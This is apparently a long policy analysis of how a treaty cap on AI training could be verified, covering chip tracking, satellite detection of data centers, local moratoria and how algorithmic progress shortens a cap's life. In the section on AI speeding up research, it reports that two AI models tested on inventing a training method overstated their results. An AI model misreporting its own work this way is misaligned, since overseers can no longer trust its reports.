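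A forbidden user can also use a chip remotely while it stays in a permitted country. In his opening statement at the hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access address the problem. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists Malaysia and Singapore among the countries they affect. Enforcing those rules requires identifying the customer, which takes cooperation from the company renting out the chips.

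### Meters inside the chip

If chips could keep a trustworthy count of their own operations, inspectors could add up the counts and would need to know much less about the chips' owners. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari reviews twenty technical methods and rates how close each is to use. Records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as chip-hours and network traffic, are ready now. Software that recognizes AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic is also ready, as long as the customer is not trying to disguise the work. It was 95% accurate in one body of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide their training.

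A meter that resists tampering does not exist yet. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Nvidia's engineers built them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can get at them. Researchers have proposed two stronger designs. One scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops work when a prepaid allowance of computation runs out. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, this would take up

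(10,000 × 40,000) / (80 × 10^9) = 0.5%

of the transistors on an H100, so space is not the obstacle. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip and has it check everything that goes in or out. It would be easier to protect physically, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the companies started at once, the meters would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034, though chips made earlier would still lack them.

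Ansari argues that the meters need only reveal tampering, not prevent it, like the seals the IAEA puts on nuclear material. But a country that tampered with the meters would still have the chips, so other governments would get no more warning than if it had expelled inspectors from a declared data center.

### What lawful owners would lose

Under a strict limit, lawful owners of AI chips would have to register them, disclose where they are kept, get permission to sell them and perhaps accept that an outside authority could switch them off. Some companies see an advantage in milder rules. Three American firms told Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. Sputnik's report notes that these firms develop location technology and would profit if verification were required.

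The more serious objection is that whoever decides who may own chips can favor friends, punish critics and charge for access. This power becomes more valuable as the economy comes to depend on AI. The 2024 report by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, which favored governing AI through hardware, warned that badly designed controls could centralize power. The H200 decision is a small example. The government had restricted such chips for national security reasons, then offered to permit sales case by case in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Even if this was a good bargain, the same discretion could be used for other purposes.

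Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, replies that such rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Governments already require drug companies to account for opioids and airlines to document engine parts, and they license nuclear plants and inspect slaughterhouses. Few people see these powers as a step toward tyranny, because legislatures set the rules, courts hear appeals and the regulator for one industry has little power over the rest of society.

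Alexander's comparison is persuasive for the early part of the supply chain. A rule requiring TSMC and three memory companies to report their production would affect almost only a handful of very large businesses, which already operate under export laws. The comparison is less persuasive for small owners and remote shutoff. Regulators of ordinary industries seldom limit how much of a general-purpose tool everyone may own, and they usually cannot disable it remotely. An international office with those powers would also lack some of the courts and elections that restrain a national agency.

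How much a chip limit concentrates power therefore depends very much on its design. A fixed cap that applies to every owner gives officials less to bargain with than licenses they grant one by one, but it also blocks harmless users, such as a hospital network or a weather service that needs more chips than the cap allows. Licenses could make exceptions for these users, but someone would then have the power to decide who counts as harmless. A lower threshold makes either problem worse because it covers more owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it also makes enforcement more expensive.

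### Do early limits create a rival industry?

A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in May 2025 that American controls had failed for this reason. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, while Chinese companies such as Huawei improved. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, but his reasoning is sound up to a point, since any buyer that the controls cut off from Nvidia is a potential customer for Huawei.

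The export controls are not the only cause of China's drive for chip independence. China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first rule on AI chips. When the United States reopened H20 sales in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying, which suggests that easier access to American chips was not enough to end the drive. But by then China had seen how abruptly Washington could cut off supplies, so the controls had probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway.

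Limits on manufacturing equipment work against this effect. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories have to make their best chips with an older type, which is slower and wastes more of the output. They still buy much of their other equipment abroad, and ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Faisal. The MATCH Act targets those sales and would give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar rules. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

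If they are right, a second supply chain could begin to appear before tamper-resistant meters are widespread. Ansari sees the same conflict, because the methods a treaty most needs may take about as long to develop as chipmaking stays concentrated. A rival industry would most weaken controls that one country imposes on another, since the target could stop buying. An agreement that included China could put inspectors in Chinese factories as well as in TSMC's. They would have to count chips in more places, but an advanced chip factory is a huge building full of specialized machines and would be much harder to hide than the chips it makes.

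## Data-center construction: what can be seen from outside, and how early

Smugglers can hide chips in boxes, but the chips for a large training run need a building with its own cooling plant and as much electricity as a small city. If constructing such buildings were banned, inspectors would not have to trace every chip. How much warning they got would depend on how early they could tell that a construction site was going to be an AI data center.

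### Sixteen months in Texas, eight in Tennessee

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is a fairly typical large site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date its progress. Builders began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings at the end of May 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips, started delivering them in June 2025, and the first building was running in late September, 16 months after the clearing began. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started running at the start of November 2026, 29 months after the clearing began. The site now has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and cost $31.2 billion.

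Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, much faster, partly because it started with an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began beside that building in February 2025, and the first 110,000 processors were running less than eight months later. By June 2026 the site had passed a million H100-equivalents. To get power quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. The company reportedly built its first Memphis cluster, Colossus 1, even faster, in 122 days (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI data centers*).

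| Stage | Abilene | Colossus 2 | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | May 2024 | February 2025 | Bare earth, even in free low-resolution images |
| Cooling equipment in place | By June 2025 | By September 2025 | Rows of large boxes with fans on top |
| First chips running | September 2025 | October 2025 | A finished building, with parked cars in place of construction trucks |
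| About a million H100-equivalents | November 2026 | June 2026 | More buildings, cooling equipment and power plant |

The electricity supply can reveal a site even earlier. Abilene's first substation, which connects the site to the grid, dates from 2022, two years before the land clearing. Permits are often more informative than images. In the United States, a data center's backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit. The application usually gives their number and size, and sometimes the owner's name and blueprints of the buildings. But local governments differ in what they publish, and a state building in secret would not publish anything.

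Without a permit, an analyst looking at cleared land can't tell whether it will become a data center or a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies data centers by a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, and cooling equipment goes in late. At Abilene the chillers for the first building were in place three months before it began operating, and at Colossus 2 the gap was six weeks. These gaps are measured from the dates of images, so the equipment may have arrived somewhat earlier. A finished roof is an earlier sign, since Epoch AI allows 150 days by default between the roof and the start of operation, but a roof doesn't distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

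A violator would then still have to train a model. Abilene's first building alone held about 127,000 H100-equivalents. At half their maximum speed, these would need about three months to match the largest training run of 2025, which took 5 × 10^26 operations. The first cluster at Colossus 2 would need about six weeks. So the warning time, measured to the end of such a run, depends heavily on what gives the site away:

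| Outsiders recognize the site from | Warning at Abilene | Warning at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A permit or informant when land clearing begins | 19 months | 9 months |
| Cooling equipment in an image | 6 months | 3 months |

The warning period ends when the first building finishes its training run, well before the whole campus is complete. But an early response can be mild, because a government can stop an empty building from training anything just by withholding a permit or a grid connection.

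### How outsiders find and measure a site

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The survey has since grown to 96 sites in several countries, and Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that it covered 46% of world capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI is a small research group using mostly public sources, and it tripled its coverage in a year. An inspectorate with government money and legal powers could presumably do better.

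Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, company announcements or other databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, its researchers searched images of Madison County and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by luck, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park.

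*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, which also studies images of nuclear sites, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that images are good for following construction at a known location but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. One case study covers a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 show fenced construction yards there, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August.

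That kind of check would be useful under a treaty that required countries to declare their sites. Inspectors could compare each site with its declaration and see whether it had grown. In Memphis, outsiders caught a breach of a limit this way without entering the property. Officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October shows 12.

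Analysts can estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. They count the units and fans, work out how much heat these can remove, and convert that to electrical power. Epoch AI expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power about 80% of the time. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, based partly on satellite images, estimates the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

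The method doesn't work everywhere. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Images also don't show who is using the chips or what for. Companies often keep their rental agreements secret, so even an inspector who has found a building and measured its power may not know whose model is inside.

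### How small a site can be before it blends in

The best available test of how a data center's size affects detection comes from the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a classifier that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This is good evidence that small sites are harder to find, but it does not show that they are impossible to find. Even a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

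The change comes at about that size because of cooling, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who report Clymer's results. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws around 10 megawatts. Its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, the size of a large supermarket, but they give off far more heat than a supermarket does. Engineers normally remove that much heat with tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore suspicious.

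A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about one megawatt and can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. From above, it looks like an ordinary commercial building. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable, but they caution that this figure rests only on Clymer's work and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site, since concealment makes detection less likely at every size. They cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

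Satellites detect signs of heat and power, so the amount of computation that can go undetected depends on how efficient the chips are. Ten megawatts would run the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s using the Nvidia chips at Abilene, but only about 5,000 using the Huawei chips at Horinger. As chips become more efficient, more computation will fit into a building that looks ordinary.

### Which training caps could satellites support?

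Suppose that a violator operates 10,000 H100s, about the largest number that inspectors might overlook if nobody took special care to hide them. At 50% of maximum speed they would pass 10^24 operations in a little over two days and 5 × 10^26 in about three years. The caps in the treaty proposals would hold them up for very different lengths of time:

| Ban on training above | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s | Who proposes it |
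|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.3 days | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^25 | 23 days | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10^26 | 7.6 months | Nobody, but California's reporting duties start here |
| 10^27 | 6.3 years | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |

These times assume 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, most frontier training now uses the faster 8-bit format, which would halve the times.

Satellites can therefore help enforce a high cap. To exceed a cap of 10^27 operations, a violator would have to run a barely detectable site for at least three years, during which an employee might talk or a better image might turn up. Exceeding it sooner would require a bigger site, which is easier to see. Satellites would do very little to enforce a cap of 10^24. A site that inspectors had overlooked could exceed it over a weekend, and one with 1,000 chips, which looks like a supermarket, could do so in just over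 three weeks. Governments would have to depend on chip records and informants to enforce a cap that low.

A cap around 10^26 is the hard case. Seven months, or less than four with 8-bit numbers, might be enough time to find a site if inspectors searched constantly and already had a list of suspicious buildings. It would not be enough if they still had to persuade another government to let them in.

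### Cryptocurrency mines, factories and lawful data centers

Electricity records offer a second way to find hidden sites, because AI data centers run around the clock while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. However, many other sites also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. Metal smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also draw steady power, as do some hospital and university campuses.

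Combining images with electricity records would remove many false alarms. Images would rule out a paper mill, which doesn't look like a data center, and electricity records would rule out a warehouse, which doesn't use 10 megawatts. A visit would settle most remaining cases within hours, because the specialized machines that mine Bitcoin cannot train a language model. False alarms at this stage therefore do little harm if inspectors have a right of entry. If they do not, a cryptocurrency mine in a rival country could remain under suspicion for years.

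The error rate matters more when the search moves to smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often Clymer's classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million commercial buildings would produce about a thousand false alarms and probably still miss the small data centers.

The bigger problem with a construction ban is that it would also block computing capacity for uses other than large training runs. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the sites in its survey to experiment, train models or run them for customers, but it does not estimate how much capacity goes to each. Experiments and serving customers probably take up most of it. A training run on 100,000 chips could match the largest run of 2025 in under four months while using about 0.5% of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips. Training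 runs have grown since then, but even several much larger ones at once would leave most chips free for other work.

Inspectors have almost no way to tell from the building whether a site trains models or serves customers, because both uses need the same power and cooling. A ban on construction would therefore stop both. If the ban exempted sites that only run existing models, inspectors would again have to tell inference from training.

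### The moratoria of 2026

American towns and states have started to restrict data centers, though for different reasons. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. For up to a year, Governor Hochul's order stops state permits for new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials write rules on electricity, water and the environment. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) quotes Hochul saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill". President Trump has argued that state rules on AI cost jobs and help China.

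In the spring, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because lawmakers would not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that 14 state legislatures have considered restrictions, but that towns and counties have enacted most existing ones.

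On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and voted against data centers in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 megawatts, and five others in the state banned them altogether. Voters worried about electricity prices, water, noise and land. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers.

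There are also proposals for a national pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes protections. The Rachel Carson Council, an environmental group, emphasizes power grids, household bills and water in its letter supporting the bill, *Action Alert*. In November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator, urged his party to support one before it lost its Senate majority.

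The main complaints are about electricity and the environment, so a company might answer them without building smaller data centers. Hawley also cosponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source so that they do not raise other customers' bills. This would address a common objection without limiting training. It would also make utility records less useful to inspectors, although on-site gas turbines are easy to see from above, as the Memphis case showed.

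The size limits reflect the same concerns. At about one kilowatt per H100, a data center just under New York's limit could hold some 50,000 chips and match the largest training run of 2025 in less than eight months. One just under the Ohio towns' 25-megawatt limit would take about 15 months. Both estimates are rough, because cooling uses some of the power and newer chips do more computation per watt. But a ban meant to prevent dangerous training would need a lower limit or would have to cover the chips as well.

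### Delay, or a different address?

None of these measures has yet had time to affect frontier training. At Abilene's pace, a data center that could not start construction in July 2026 would have begun operating in about November 2027.

A state moratorium will probably move sites more than it delays them. Companies choose locations mainly for electricity and have little need to be near their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. New York had not attracted the largest data centers before its moratorium, so it displaces little construction. Texas has 14 of the sites in Epoch AI's survey, more than any other state.

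Ohio matters more because it has seven of those sites, but a developer turned away by one town can try the next. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and Epoch AI counts political opposition there and in Michigan as a real risk to OpenAI's building program. The industry worries more that the restrictions will spread. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates are concerned New York's example will encourage Democrats in other states. If enough states with spare electricity followed, the restrictions would start to delay companies as well as limit where they can build.

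A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but about a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, so few countries could take over the whole American building program. Individual sites could still move abroad. One of the five largest in the survey by power is in Malaysia. American export rules would determine which chips a relocated site could get.

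A moratorium on data-center construction could slow the frontier fairly soon. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2027 might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest site today has 1.1 million. If construction stopped now, that run would take more than twice as long at a single site, though a company might instead spread the work over several sites.

A ban on new construction would give no warning about data centers already running. Colossus 2 could match the largest training run of 2025 in less than eleven days. The ban also would not stop owners from replacing old chips with better ones. If Huawei's site at Horinger had chips as efficient as those at Abilene, the same 170 megawatts would support about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, and satellite images might show no new construction.

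## Falling compute requirements: how better algorithms use up the warning

Limits on chips, buildings and training runs all rely on measuring computation, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. A model that needs a frontier data center this year may need only a small part of one a few years later. Researchers usually express this algorithmic progress as the factor by which the requirement falls each year, and published estimates run from about 3 to 60. The margin in the MIRI draft might therefore last nearly six years at the lowest estimate or only 18 months at the highest.

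### Measuring the rate

If a model matches the test score of one released two years earlier but took a ninth of the computation to train, methods improved by a factor of three a year. Real comparisons are harder because many developers keep secret how much computation they use for training, and models get top scores on most tests within a few years.

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted equations relating each model's size, training data and date to how well it predicted text. They estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a little under a factor of three each year. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 17.6 months across their ten best-fitting equations. The study covered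 only pre-training, the main run on large amounts of text, and not the further training that now follows it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure, a factor of about 3.5 a year, based on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Studies that score models on practical tests tend to give faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many tests on one scale, and its main method gives a factor of about 6 a year. That figure depends heavily on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

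Aaron Scher, one of the four researchers behind the MIRI draft, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took scores that combine ten tests and set a threshold at every five points. For each threshold, he picked out the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them, and drew a line through them. At the median threshold, the training computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward thresholds with better data gave a factor of 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

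Estimates from individual thresholds ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold reduction a year. The highest estimate starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less about a week later, too soon for better methods to explain the difference. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other compute-heavy model lowers the average to 44 but leaves the median at 16. Scher's best guess is 20 rather than 60, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. A commenter who thought the method unreliable still expected the computation needed for one level of performance to fall by a factor of about 13 in the following year.

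In February 2026 Ho reviewed all of this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and settled on a factor of 10 a year, counting all stages of training. Ho also conceded that the 2024 study had wrongly assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, an error that could make its figure much too high or too low.

| Source | What it compares | Yearly factor |
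|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64, after a later update) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of the tasks that models complete | 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests on one scale | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgment from all the evidence | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Least computation to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 (best guess 20) |

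### Which rate applies to a ban

The fast estimates measure catching up to a level that somebody has already reached. Followers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training computation, according to Epoch AI. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the original.

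A training cap is meant to keep anyone from building a model more capable than any that exists, and nobody can distill such a model from a larger one. The slower rates are therefore a better guide to how long it would be before anyone could build the first dangerous model. Once somebody has built one, perhaps just before the ban, the faster rates apply to everyone else who wants a copy.

A ban might also slow algorithmic progress itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gains by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten, far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho's study implies for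 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, a design common until 2017, with the transformer, which underlies today's chatbots, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed about a sixth of the LSTM's computation for the same accuracy at 10^15 operations, and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the improvements they studied reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3,360. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

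If large gains appear only in large runs, a limit on computation would make new methods harder to discover as well as to use. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason. Their evidence is thin, since no experiment went much beyond 10^18 operations and they extrapolated the rest. This effect would also help the MIRI draft less than it seems to, because the draft's cap is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget in their calculation. A laboratory that obeyed the cap could still discover and use an advance as large as the transformer. A cap near 10^22 operations would hinder such advances much more.

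Improving training data may not depend on scale in the same way as improving model designs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) finds that newer training text contributed more to the gains in pre-training than newer model designs did. Filtering and rewriting text takes far fewer chips than testing new designs in large runs, so a limit on computation would do less to stop it.

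### How long a fixed cap lasts

Let C0 be the computation that a dangerous model would need with today's methods, C the cap, and g the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. After t years the model needs C0/g^t. It fits under the cap when that equals C, which happens after

t = ln(C0/C) / ln(g) years.

If C0 is 5 × 10^26, the size of the largest run of 2025, and C is 10^24, then C0/C is 500 and its natural logarithm is about 6.2. Dividing 6.2 by ln(3), ln(10) and ln(60) gives the middle row below.

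| A dangerous model needs today | Cap lasts at 3 a year | At 10 a year | At 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^28 | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

Nobody knows C0. It could be higher than the compute used in any run so far, or lower than that used in some of them, if an existing model needs only better further training to become dangerous. Because the answer depends on the logarithm of C0, an error of a factor of ten changes it by only about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. By the same arithmetic, making the cap ten times stricter adds at most about two years.

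The largest training run, used as a reference point, also keeps growing. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 operations. Michael Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026) cites *New York Times* figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for a model that is probably Claude Mythos 5. If a dangerous model needs at least 10^27 operations with today's methods, the cap would last 6.3 years at the slow rate, 3 at the middle rate and 1.7 at the fast rate.

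Matching Grok 4's level now takes less compute. After 17 months of algorithmic progress, it would take about 10^26 operations if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 2 × 10^25 if it fell by a factor of 10. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, matching Grok 4 would take 1.5 × 10^24 operations, which is almost within the cap.

The warning shrinks well before the cap fails. Take a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the largest that inspectors might overlook, running at half speed. If a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 operations when the ban begins, the site needs more than three years to train one. Better methods shorten the run:

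| Start of the secret run | At 3 a year | At 10 a year | At 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the ban begins | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| One year later | 13 months | 3.8 months | 19 days |
| Two years later | 4.2 months | 12 days | 8 hours |

In the middle column, inspectors who need six months to find such a site and act would succeed at the start but fail a year later, even though the cap would still have more than a year and a half left.

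### Longer reasoning and further training

A developer can also make a model more capable without a larger main training run, for example by having it reason at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as conventional models trained with about ten times as much computation. An earlier study of other improvements made after the main run, such as teaching a model to use tools, found that a single technique usually helped a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 30.

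A tenfold gain of this kind has the same effect as raising the cap tenfold. It shortens the time the cap remains effective by 2.1 years if methods otherwise improve threefold a year, and by one year if they improve tenfold. Ho's estimate of threefold a year excludes such gains, so they are additional. The faster estimates already include some of them, so subtracting those again would count them twice.

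Longer reasoning costs more each time someone uses the model. Within eight months of releasing Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba released a model that outperformed it, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a tenth of the training computation. But Scher found the newer model more expensive to run because it writes much longer answers.

Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might still need large, monitored sites. Scher is less reassured, because the cost of a single task is usually small. In one study of AI-written cyberattacks, a successful exploit cost about $24. They can both be right, because different harms require different amounts of inference. Someone who wants one working exploit or one set of laboratory instructions can run a great deal of reasoning on a few chips, while a project that runs thousands of AI researchers day and night needs a data center. A ban on training would not restrict the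 first user. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats limits on training, further training and inference as three separate powers that authorities may need.

### Training spread over many small sites

Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, because they exchange results at every step. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine compressed records of what changed. An ordinary internet connection can carry these records.

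In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 sites on three continents took part at once, each with eight H100s, half the number at which the MIRI draft would require monitoring. The chips were busy for 83% to 96% of the time, so communication cost at most about a sixth of their capacity. In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B, which they called the largest run of this kind. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run took

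6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

They report that it performs about as well as models trained in one place with similar amounts of computation. The run is about a thousandth the size of Grok 4's but nearly half the MIRI draft's cap.

That draft would let a site with up to 16 H100s go undeclared. If a violator linked many such sites and lost 17% of their capacity to communication, it would need about ten sites to reach 10^24 operations in six months, and about 4,800 to reach 5 × 10^26. A company or a government agency could hide ten small server rooms, but thousands would require so many chips and people that somebody would probably talk. Distributed training is therefore a modest threat as long as a dangerous model needs a frontier-sized run. Algorithmic progress makes the threat serious, because if the compute required falls tenfold each year, the 4,800 sites become 48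 after two years.

To enforce the draft's ban on splitting runs in this way, Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but admits that a skilled operator might disguise them. Intelligence agencies would then have to find the operation directly. Meanwhile, leading companies and small groups keep publishing better techniques.

### Does AI speed up the research?

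People made most of the progress covered by the estimates above. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested models on the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

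The two findings are compatible because most research work consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing failures, and a model can lead many such tasks without producing a good new idea. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If algorithmic progress of a factor of 10 a year sped up by that much, the cap's life would fall from 2.7 years to 2. The true effect could be smaller, since people still have to check the results, or larger, since cheap labor lets a company try ideas it would otherwise have skipped.

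The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is a better reason for concern than the 26% itself. According to Epoch AI, Ho thinks a shortage of computation would probably prevent a runaway acceleration even after AI takes over the research, but still puts a 15% chance on a 100,000-fold gain within a year. At that rate, a cap with a 500-fold margin would last about six months.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

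To keep its original margin as compute requirements fall, the cap has to fall by a factor of g every year. A treaty could set a schedule for these reductions in advance, so that the cap would fall unless the United States and China both agreed to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, either country can block a lower cap by doing nothing.

Lowering the cap on a schedule helps even if the cap falls more slowly than methods improve. If the cap fell by a factor of 3 each year while methods improved by a factor of 10, a 500-fold margin would last 5.2 years, compared with 2.7 years under a fixed cap.

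But lowering the cap each year also forbids more harmless activity. If the cap starts at 10^24 operations and falls by a factor of 3 a year, after about 13 months it is below the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020. After 4.2 years it reaches 10^22 operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in two weeks. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, it reaches that level in two years. By then the ban would cover ordinary university research, most of which has nothing to do with frontier models.

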